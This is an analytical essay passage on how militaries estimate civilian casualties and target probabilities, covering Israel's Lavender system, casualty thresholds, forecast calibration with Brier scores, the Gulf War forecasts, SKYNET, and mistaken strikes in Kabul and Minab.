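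The Israeli military (IDF) rejected much of this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military uses no AI system to predict whether someone is a terrorist. Its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm.

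The officers' account and the IDF's description of its rules could both be true, since people under pressure to produce targets may skip a check that the rules require. The IDF's denial that it uses AI for prediction is harder to believe, because in a 2023 lecture the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the military had used it in 2021. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reporting without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence suggests the IDF put speed ahead of accuracy.

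### Counting civilians through their phones

Officers also needed to know how many civilians were in each house. In the first week, according to B., they "didn't really count people", because they could not tell who was at home. Later they relied partly on mobile phone data. A Reuters report on the Times investigation, carried by Nukta, says the military used a "crude statistical model".

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a system that uses phones' connections to cell towers to estimate how many people remain in an area. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and the fighting had badly damaged the phone network. A family with dead phones could disappear from the data without leaving home, and commanders might wrongly conclude that the area was empty. Just Security reports that operational data the military had apparently posted online by mistake contained population figures consistent with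 a ten-year-old census. It adds that officers very rarely seem to have checked for civilians at the time of a strike.

Even accurate phone data could give a misleading estimate for a particular house. +972 Magazine described software that took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had gone, a house that normally held ten people would count as holding five. But families tend to leave together, so the house is more likely to hold ten people or none than five.

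The timing of the strikes would make this error worse. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and his return is a sign that the family is still there. Suppose 100 homes each held ten civilians before the war, and 50 of those families have left. If marked men go home only to families who stayed, the military will bomb only occupied houses. Because half the residents have left, the software predicts five deaths in each house, or 250 in 50 strikes, but the houses contain 500 civilians. The forecast is too low even though the software's count of people who left is exact.

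The IDF told the Guardian that it uses a variety of methods to make its estimates as accurate as possible, but did not describe those methods. Human Rights Watch sent detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer by September.

### Comparing estimates with outcomes

Armed forces can test a casualty estimate by counting the casualties afterwards, but they have often done this badly. In 2021 the New York Times published more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against the Islamic State. One covered a July 2016 strike on the village of Tokhar in northern Syria. American forces believed they had killed 85 fighters, and later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have been among them. The Times found that more than 120 villagers had died.

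The files show that the military sometimes missed most of the deaths, but not how often, because they cover only strikes that led somebody to report civilian harm. The reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal had earlier tried to avoid this problem by visiting strike sites in parts of northern Iraq. They found civilian deaths in one strike in five, whereas the American-led coalition had acknowledged about one death for every 157 strikes. Their sample came from only a few areas, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

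Poor counts of civilian deaths hide errors in the estimates, as with the body count in Vietnam. In 2022 the research institute RAND reviewed the Pentagon's procedures at the request of Congress and found considerable weaknesses in how the military investigated civilian harm. Practices varied between regions, and RAND concluded that the department lacked the organisation, training and equipment to do the job properly.

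A proposal quoted by Defense Daily would use data from past strikes to correct collateral damage estimates. Commanders could then attack targets they now avoid only because the estimates are too high, and civilians would be better protected where the estimates are too low. The Pentagon replies that it already updates its method with data from strikes. This claim would be easier to accept if it published predicted casualties alongside actual ones.

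Outsiders have counts of the people killed by strikes in Gaza, but few of the military's forecasts. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths. Without the forecasts, nobody can tell whether these strikes went wrong or killed about as many people as officers expected.

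An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths in the attack that killed the Hamas brigade commander Ayman Nofal on 17 October 2023. A resident remembered about 50 bodies and 200 wounded on the first day, and people kept digging for several more days. The final toll may have been well below 300, but comparing it with the authorised number would not test the army's forecast, because the army could have authorised more deaths than it expected.

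### Two hundred strikes

A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike does not limit the total across all strikes. Suppose the limit is 20 and officers plan 200 strikes, each expected to kill 15 civilians. Every strike is within the limit, so the officers can approve 3,000 expected civilian deaths, 15 at a time, without a senior commander having to approve any of them.

Someone might well refuse to approve 3,000 civilian deaths to kill 200 junior militants, yet approve any one of the 200 strikes, because 15 deaths do not seem extraordinary beside a limit of 20. A commander who reviewed only strikes above the limit would not see any of these.

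Because each strike is expected to kill 15 civilians, lowering the limit per strike from 20 to 15 would change nothing, while lowering it to 14 would send every strike to a higher authority. Under a daily limit of 500 deaths, officers could carry out 33 of these strikes a day. The whole series would then take a week or more, which would at least give someone a reason to look at the total expected deaths.

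Forecasting errors add up across strikes. A single strike that kills 30 people when the forecast was 15 might look like bad luck. But if the method always predicts half the true number, 200 strikes that were each recorded with a forecast of 15 deaths will kill 6,000 people instead of the predicted 3,000.

### How far experts disagree

One argument for a fixed limit is that the proportionality rule gives commanders little guidance. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked experts how much civilian harm would be proportionate in hypothetical attacks. The experts disagreed widely about how many deaths a given military advantage could justify.

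Such disagreement is a problem for the legal standard of the reasonable commander, which assumes that well-informed people will reach roughly similar conclusions. If one commander accepts 5 deaths for a target and another accepts 50, the civilians' protection depends mostly on who is on duty. The experiment may overstate how much officers disagree in real operations, where they have more information and can discuss a case with lawyers and colleagues. But discussion can also lead a whole headquarters to adopt a permissive view, as some of the Israeli officers say happened after 7 October.

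A threshold makes decisions more consistent, but that doesn't mean the number is right. Officers who apply a limit of 20 civilian deaths to every strike on a junior militant will agree with each other even if most experts would reject some of the strikes.

### Restraint or allowance

The best evidence that thresholds restrain commanders comes from B.'s complaint about the limit of five. Under that limit, officers could not bomb a house if they thought the whole family was home, but they could once the limit rose. In the campaign against the Islamic State, Gersten's staff "ran zero for the longest time", so a strike expected to kill even one civilian needed permission. War on the Rocks also treats the American requirement that projected harm stay below an authorised threshold as a form of restraint, and contrasts it with Israel's conduct in Gaza.

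Written limits also leave a record. Journalists could report that Israel had allowed 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant because the number was written in an order. If each officer had relied on their own judgment of what was proportionate, the change after 7 October would have been much harder to prove.

The objection to such limits is that officers can come to treat them as allowances. An Israeli officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. said that commanders told him, "You are allowed to kill them along with many civilians." Officers applied the limit to all suspected junior militants, without weighing each one's importance against the harm to people around him. Other officers said that this saved time, but it did so by removing the judgement that the law requires. Killing three civilians to destroy something of almost no military value may be excessive even if the limit is 20. The IDF denies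 approving strikes by category.

Where commanders set a threshold largely determines whether it restrains strikes or permits them. If the limit is zero, someone must justify every expected civilian death. A limit of 20 would seldom protect a family living with a junior militant, because most family homes hold fewer than 20 people.

The Pentagon removed the threshold from its general doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that this took away a "forcing mechanism" for discussing how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Her argument is persuasive if the discussion takes place before the campaign and covers the total number of civilian deaths. Officers can no longer mistake the threshold for permission, but a strike expected to kill 30 civilians may also no longer go automatically to someone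 with the authority to refuse it.

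## Calibration: when a stated probability deserves trust

A threshold protects civilians only if the estimates that officers compare with it are roughly right, and a single strike can't show whether they are. Suppose an adviser gives a 90 per cent probability that a house holds a militant commander, and it holds only a family. The adviser may have been careless, or this may have been the one case in ten when a 90 per cent estimate is expected to be wrong. To find out, someone has to compare many of the adviser's estimates with what happened.

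### How to score a probability

An adviser is well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely prove true about 70 per cent of the time, and the same holds for their other probabilities. The Brier score, which Friedman and colleagues used in their experiments with officials, measures the average error:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false.

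Suppose an adviser says 90 per cent on 100 occasions and is right on 60. Each correct call adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 33, which averages to a score of 0.33, where lower is better. An adviser who said 60 per cent each time would score 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, which is still better than the adviser who said 90 per cent.

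If 60 of 100 houses hold a commander, an adviser who says 60 per cent for every house is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. That adviser lacks resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. A more useful adviser might say 90 per cent for 50 of the houses, of which 45 hold a commander, and 30 per cent for the other 50, of which 15 do. This adviser is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the first adviser (lower is better).

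The Brier score equals uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how often the statements are true, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4. Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability the adviser stated and how often statements given that probability were true. Resolution is subtracted because it improves the score, and lower scores are better.

| Adviser | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
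|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always says 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Says 90% or 30% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Calibration error is easier to correct than a failure to distinguish between cases. If a commander knows that events an adviser called 90 per cent likely have happened 60 per cent of the time, the commander can read 90 as 60. But if the adviser gives every house the same probability, adjusting it will not help the commander tell the houses apart.

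### Bin Laden's compound

In spring 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes the advice he received at a meeting in March. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there at 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director of intelligence, said 60 per cent. Most others said about 80, but some said as low as 40 or 30. The lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" of analysts whose job was to argue against the evidence.

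Obama found this confusing. "This is 50-50," he said, according to Bowden (2012), in *The point of the spear*.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama should have combined the estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the house into one number. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns, without knowing which is which. If 40 per cent of the marbles in one urn are red and 80 per cent in the other, the chance of drawing red is 60 per cent. Treating estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent as equally credible gives an average of 69 per cent. More credible estimates should get more weight, and the Red Team's should get less because it had orders to be sceptical. On this view, Obama gave the low estimates too much weight. The danger of a failed raid was a reason to hesitate over launching it, but it didn't make bin Laden any less likely to be there.

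The Brier score of an averaged estimate is also never worse than the average score of the individual estimates. Bin Laden was there, so the four estimates score 0.14 on average, while their average scores 0.10. If he had been somewhere else, the scores would have been 0.52 and 0.47.

Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that by "50-50" Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and that he wasn't estimating odds. Kay cites a later interview in which Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty as opposed to actually providing you with more useful information". This is a plausible account of what Obama meant, but he still needed at least a rough idea of the odds, since he would presumably not have sent the helicopters if the chance had been 2 per cent.

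Averaging can also give a badly wrong estimate when advisers have seen different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40. The average is 35 per cent, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher probability than either. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes's rule gives about 84 per cent. This was probably not a serious problem in 2011, since Morell said of himself and his colleagues, "We are all looking at the same things."

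The raid found bin Laden, but that doesn't prove the 95 per cent estimate was the best one. When forecasts are scored on a single event, whoever was most certain of the right answer always scores best, even if they were reckless.

### Probability and confidence

Obama's advisers were also confusing how likely it was that bin Laden was there with their confidence, meaning how good their evidence was. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and people can be highly confident in that number. An analyst who knows nothing about a building might also say there is a 50 per cent chance that it is occupied, but one photograph could change that estimate completely.

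American intelligence agencies usually describe confidence as low, medium or high. Friedman and Zeckhauser would rather have analysts explain an estimate's responsiveness, meaning how far it might move if they learned more. In one of their invented scenarios, analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70 per cent and have no promising sources left. A month later they might say 60, 70 or 80 per cent. In another, analysts also say 70 per cent, but have a 35 per cent chance of confirming within the month that he is there and a 15 per cent chance of ruling it out. Otherwise their estimate will stay the same. The average of their possible future estimates is 0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.5 × 70, or 70 per cent. This average has to equal their current estimate, because if they expected the estimate to rise on average, they should already have raised it.

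A president should treat the two estimates alike if he must act today, but not if he can wait a month. If he were told only "70 per cent, medium confidence", he would not know which of the two he had.

Friedman and Zeckhauser apply their rule only to the probability of a single event. They would not reduce a range of possible casualties to one number, because a raid that will probably kill 10 people but might kill 200 is a different choice from one that will almost certainly kill 30.

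### How well analysts and officials do

The most encouraging evidence about real intelligence forecasts comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which examined reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions gave numerical probabilities on a nine-point scale. Two outside experts determined the outcomes, which left 1,514 forecasts to score.

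The Brier score was 0.074, which is 0.240 for uncertainty plus 0.016 for calibration error, minus 0.182 for resolution. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. They were mainly at fault for being underconfident, since events they considered likely happened more often than they had forecast. They were most cautious about hard questions and those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the forecasts to more extreme points on the same scale would have cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warned other agencies not to copy this correction without first studying their own forecasts. A follow-up paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

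Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the Canadian forecasts showed exceptional skill. Tetlock's earlier research had found political experts to be poor forecasters, but many of their forecasts looked five years ahead or more, while 96 per cent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a nearly perfect score, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The Canadian experts had rated the questions' difficulty when they already knew the answers. Tetlock and Mellers compared the problem to forecasting the weather, which seldom changes in Phoenix but often does in St Louis.

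Friedman found much worse results in his 2025 study of 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were attending courses at four military colleges. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

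The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. The two minutes of training mentioned earlier improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a good improvement for so little training, but the trained officials still scored worse on average than if they had always answered 50 per cent.

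The officials were also too ready to accept whatever possibility the question raised. Friedman asked half of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. A staff that asks only whether a building is a command post may therefore get too high a probability, and would do better to ask what else the building could be.

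These two studies disagree partly because they tested forecasters under different conditions. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own region, consulted colleagues and had to defend their forecasts to a manager. Friedman's officials gave quick answers on many subjects, with little at stake. A forecast for a strike that a staff has studied for months is probably closer to the Canadian case. An estimate for a target that appeared ten minutes ago is closer to Friedman's survey, although the officer making it would take it more seriously than the officials took the survey.

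Friedman's later findings also weaken his earlier criticism of Obama. He now advises officials to treat an outcome that seems likely as closer to 60 per cent than to 90, and to discount other people's estimates in the same way. A president who heard estimates mostly around 80 per cent and lowered them towards 60 would be following that advice. Lowering them to 50 is harder to defend, particularly as these advisers had spent months on the evidence.

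### The casualty forecasts of 1991

Few casualty forecasts for whole wars have been tested as publicly as those for the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States assembled a coalition to drive the Iraqi army out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects soldiers' and scholars' predictions of American casualties.

| Forecaster | Date | Casualties | Killed |
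|---|---|---|---|
| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | 4,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 at the low end |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | December 1990 | about 3,000 to 16,000 | 1,049 to 4,136 |
| US Central Command medical staff | December 1990 | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | January 1991 | no figure | under 1,000 |
| Army Personnel Command | February 1991 | 20,000 in the first five days | no figure |
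| **Actual** | | **about 615** | **148** |

The actual figures, from The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016), cover only combat losses. Another 235 Americans died in accidents and other non-hostile circumstances. The military's figure of 20,000 was more than 30 times too high, and even the lowest casualty figure in the table was about five times too high.

Some of the military's numbers may have been planning figures rather than forecasts. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, later told senators that 20,000 was a "worst-case estimate". According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Was Ready for 20,000 Casualties* (1991), he had 18,000 hospital beds and 41,000 medical staff ready. That sounds like planning, but the medical staff reportedly told the defence secretary that they were "anticipating" 20,000 casualties. Marshall had to ask MacArthur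 about the same ambiguity in 1945. Outsiders also confused the two, as Edward Kennedy did in a Senate speech against the war when he cited the 45,000 body bags that the Pentagon had sent to the region as evidence of the likely death toll.

Padding a planning figure also has drawbacks. Anderson (2020) argues in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* that the high estimates led the Army to prioritize medical support over combat power, and that this added risk to the mission.

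The earliest forecasts probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps. The administration approved a larger force and a flanking attack instead, partly because of the casualties a frontal attack might cause. The forecasts therefore helped change the decision, but they can't be scored, because the attack they described never happened. That problem doesn't apply to the Army's forecast of February 1991, which came after the change of plan and several weeks of bombing.

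In another defence, Epstein told The Seattle Times (*Prophets And Losses*, 1991) that the Iraqis had not resisted, and that "If war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." This may be fair to the model, but Epstein had published a forecast of American casualties, and whether the Iraqi army would fight was a large part of what he needed to predict. Posen had drawn his casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973, so, like Leahy and King, he faced the problem of choosing a reference class. Edward Luttwak, a strategist who had warned of thousands of deaths, said he had never meant to give his real forecast, because "As an advocate, you only make forecasts when they are conducive to your advocacy."

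Mearsheimer, who judged the Iraqi army far weaker than the American one, did best. But his forecast of "under 1,000" would also have been right if 900 Americans had died. Anderson prefers the forecast of 3,337 casualties that Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel, based on data from past battles. It was closer than the Army's but still more than five times too high, and The Seattle Times reported that Dupuy had predicted up to 15,000. Forecasters who publish several numbers tend to look better if readers remember only the closest.

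All these people were forecasting the same war, and most made the same mistake about Iraqi resistance, so their errors are closer to one failure than to five independent ones. They also don't show that military forecasts are always too high. In 1945, for example, the forecast of the number of Japanese troops on Kyushu was far too low.

### A program that was 90 per cent confident and 25 per cent right

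Software can also be overconfident. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, reports that the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, and then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90 per cent confidence.

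If the program gave 90 per cent confidence to every answer and was right on about a quarter of them, its Brier score would be 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50 per cent. The real score is unknown, because Simpson was summarising a test in a talk. The test also involved only one image-recognition program from 2021, so it doesn't show how well today's language models forecast.

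Simpson blamed the training data, and an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in training images from one sensor, 90 of every 100 long shapes with a raised end are missile launchers, so the program learns to give such shapes an accurate score of 90 per cent. A new sensor then views the ground from overhead, where fuel lorries produce much the same shape and only 25 of every 100 such shapes are launchers. The program still reports 90 per cent, because nothing in the new images corrects what it learned from the old ones.

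A user can't detect this from the score alone. The Air Force found the problem because it knew which objects were missiles. In a war, the enemy may camouflage its launchers or build decoys, and collecting enough confirmed examples to retest the program can take a long time. The Pentagon also has far fewer pictures of Chinese missiles than driverless-car companies have of pedestrians, and those companies can film more.

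Low accuracy is a separate problem from poor calibration. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. A program that is right 30 per cent of the time in fog can still help an officer decide where to look next if it reports 30 per cent confidence, but the officer may stop looking if it reports 90 per cent.

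### What nobody can score

Many forecasts about killing are never scored. About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numbers were too vague, or their outcomes too mixed, for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. Schwarzkopf complained that intelligence reports on bomb damage in Iraq had so many qualifiers that "no matter what happened, it would have been right". Other forecasts are clear enough to score, but nobody checks them. Before the Gulf War, the US government estimated that bombing would kill up to 120,000 Iraqi soldiers. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in March that nobody had asked the Pentagon's analysts to check this estimate.

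Strikes that never take place leave a larger gap in the evidence. Suppose an adviser rates 1,000 houses and the commander bombs only those with at least a 90 per cent chance of holding a militant. Investigators may later learn who was in the bombed houses, but usually not who was in the others. They can then check whether about 90 per cent of the houses rated at 90 per cent held a militant, but they can't do the same for houses rated at 40 per cent. They also can't measure resolution across all the houses, because a house that held a militant but was rated low looks the same in the records as one that held none.

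Prevention creates a similar problem. If an adviser warns that militants will probably attack tomorrow and aircraft kill them tonight, no attack follows, whether the warning was correct or a false alarm. Mandel and Barnes left out conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", which made up 15 per cent of the judgements they collected. Every claim that a strike will save lives is a conditional forecast, so even the good Canadian record is little evidence of how far to trust them.

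Near misses are also hard to score. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a forecaster who warns of a deadly clash between Chinese and Japanese forces by a certain date. If no clash happens by then, the forecaster gets a worse score than somebody who saw no danger, even if a nervous junior officer almost opened fire.

Showing that errors are very rare takes far more cases than most people expect. Suppose a program has identified 100 targets without a mistake. If its true error rate were 3 per cent, the chance of a clean record would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent, so a 3 per cent rate is still just compatible with that record. At that rate, 390 of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war would have been wrong. For larger samples without errors, the highest error rate still compatible with the record is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases,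 so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake. The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the real ones, and that someone would have noticed a mistake.

A good average score can hide the error that matters most. An adviser who gives a catastrophe zero probability on 1,000 occasions and is wrong once gets a Brier score of 0.001, which is almost perfect. As Tetlock and Mellers put it, analysts who were "only wrong once and missed World War III" should not expect praise. A logarithmic score would reveal this error because it gives an infinite penalty when an event judged impossible happens. But neither score reflects how many people an error kills, so somebody has to examine the worst errors separately.

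### Checking part of a counterfactual

A forecast of lives saved usually combines several claims, some of which can be checked. Suppose an adviser says that militants in a farmhouse will bomb a market on Friday and kill 60 people, and that an air strike tonight would prevent the bombing but kill three civilians.

| Claim | Possible check after the strike |
|---|---|
| The militants are in the farmhouse | Identify the dead |
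| They have a bomb | Search the ruins |
| They plan to attack on Friday | Examine phones and question prisoners |
| The strike will kill three civilians | Count the dead |
| The bombers would have reached the market | None for this plot, only the record of similar ones |
| The bomb would have killed 60 people | None for this plot, only the tolls of past market bombings |

These checks can refute the forecast more easily than they can confirm it. If the dead turn out to be farm workers, the strike did not save 60 people. If they were militants with a bomb, the forecast is still unconfirmed, because their attack might have failed or killed only five people.

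Rubio's argument for attacking Iran can be divided in the same way. Captured documents might confirm or disprove his claim that Iranian field commanders already had orders to hit American forces. Investigators can also count the American casualties that followed the attack, but they can only estimate how many waiting would have caused.

A forecast that can't be checked in a single case can sometimes be checked across a group, if chance spares some of the targets. Dell and Querubin estimated what would have happened to bombed hamlets in Vietnam without the bombing by comparing them with almost identical hamlets that a rounding rule had spared. Bad weather could allow a similar test of attack warnings. Suppose planners want to strike 100 suspected cells, giving each an 80 per cent chance of attacking within a week, and storms ground the aircraft assigned to 20 of them. If the forecasts are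 accurate and the storms don't also hinder the militants, about 16 of those 20 cells should attack. If only two do, the planners have good reason to doubt their forecasts for the other 80.

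## The estimate that assumes the target is correct

Analysts estimate collateral damage on the assumption that the target is what they believe it to be. Even if an adviser gives a well-calibrated probability that a house holds militants, that probability isn't included in the estimate for the house. If the analysts are wrong about the target, the intended targets are civilians too, but they aren't counted in the estimate.

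### Adding the mistaken case

A complete forecast has to cover both possibilities:

Expected civilian deaths = (probability the target is correct × civilian deaths if it is correct) + (probability it is mistaken × civilian deaths if it is mistaken)

Suppose analysts believe that ten men in a house are militants. They expect a strike to kill all ten, along with two civilians next door, so they forecast two civilian deaths. But they are only 80 per cent sure about the men, who may be labourers sharing the house. If the men are labourers, the strike would kill 12 civilians. The expected number of civilian deaths is therefore 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4, twice the forecast. If a senior officer had to approve any strike expected to kill more than three civilians, this one would need approval under the full estimate but not under the analysts' forecast.

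If a strike would kill the same people whether or not the target is correctly identified, the expected civilian deaths equal the civilian deaths already forecast plus the probability of a mistake multiplied by the number of supposed militants. Here that is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. Analysts also have a bad incentive, because relabeling a doubtful man as a militant lowers the collateral damage estimate even though the strike will kill the same people.

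The probability that the target is correct also has to be calibrated. The Air Force's experimental program reported 90 per cent confidence when it was right about a quarter of the time. For ten supposed militants, a 90 per cent probability adds one expected civilian death, while a 25 per cent probability adds 7.5. A mistaken strike gains nothing, so the expected military advantage should shrink along with the probability.

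An average of four deaths can mislead, since this strike would kill either two civilians or twelve. A commander needs to see both death tolls and the probability of each. A low average also doesn't excuse bombing a building that may well be a school, because the law doesn't let a commander treat doubt about a target as just another factor to weigh. If there is doubt about whether a school or similar building has a military use, Additional Protocol I requires a commander to presume that it does not, as Just Security explains.

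### A detector that is right about 99 people in 100

The probability that a target is correct is easy to overstate when fighters are rare. Suppose 1,000 fighters live among a million people. A detector flags 90 per cent of the fighters (its sensitivity) and 1 per cent of everyone else (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Others | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
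| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99 per cent of the population correctly, so a contractor could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate. But only 8.3 per cent of the people it flags are fighters, so an officer who treated everyone on the list as a fighter would be wrong about 11 of every 12.

The detector's list is unreliable mainly because the base rate is low, here one fighter per thousand people. If 100,000 of the million were fighters, the same detector would flag 90,000 of them and 9,000 others, so 91 per cent of the people on its list would be fighters. Israeli staff found that about 10 per cent of a sample from Lavender's output was wrong. They were at least measuring errors among the people it had marked, which is the figure an officer needs.

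A second check can help a great deal. If another detector with the same error rates were used on everyone on the list of 10,890, it would keep 810 fighters and about 100 others, so 89 per cent of those left would be fighters. This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on phone records, both may wrongly flag a taxi driver who often calls a militant's relatives.

### SKYNET

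In 2015 the news site The Intercept published slides that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They describe SKYNET, a program that searched the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. It scored people on factors such as their travel, their calls and how often they swapped SIM cards. One of its top results was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included interviewing militants.

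Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup criticised the program in Ars Technica in 2016. According to the slides, one version had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent when set to find half the couriers, and an improved version cut this to 0.008 per cent. Across 55 million people, those rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. The number of real couriers is unknown, but if there were 1,000, the improved version would flag 500 of them and 4,400 other people.

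The test behind these rates was also weak. The NSA had only seven known couriers, so it trained the program on six and looked for the seventh among 100,000 people chosen at random. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that seven couriers were far too few to train and test a model.

The article's headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people, which goes well beyond what the slides show. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that American drones had killed a total of roughly 2,500 to 4,000 people in Pakistan, so the United States cannot have attacked more than a small fraction of 99,000 people. Martin Robbins pointed out in the Guardian that the program was looking for couriers, and an intelligence agency might prefer to follow couriers to their leaders rather than kill them. Analysts may also have examined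 only the highest scores, where false alarms could be less common.

Human review may not have offered much protection, though. The slides identify Zaidan as an Al Jazeera employee and still list him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." The base-rate criticism is sound, but nobody outside the government knows whether a SKYNET score ever contributed to a strike.

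### Kabul, 29 August 2021

People can misidentify a target even when no program is involved. On 26 August 2021, as the United States was evacuating Kabul, a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans. American intelligence then warned of another attack, involving a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Three days after the bombing, drone operators followed a white Corolla for about eight hours and fired a missile at it as it stopped in a courtyard.

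The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. The people watching had mistaken the water containers he loaded into his car for explosives. Because they saw only one other man near the car, they had "reasonable certainty" that the strike would kill no civilians. That forecast was wrong about Ahmadi, and it would still have missed nine civilian deaths if he had been a bomber.

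General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it a "righteous strike". Officials said it had prevented an attack on the airport, but nobody in the car was planning one. The government defended the strike this way for almost three weeks, until the Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published a reconstruction of Ahmadi's day.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought it was easy to miss. He recommended assigning someone to challenge strike planners' conclusions.

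### The school in Minab

Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) record to produce the coordinates for the strike at Minab on 28 February 2026. The Shajarah Tayyebeh school occupied a building that had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. But according to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt.

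Even a small doubt about the record would have changed the casualty forecast. If staff had assigned a 1 per cent chance that the building was a school and that 165 people inside would die, the formula would have given 1.65 expected deaths. Writing down that 1 per cent would also have given them a reason to look for a recent photograph.

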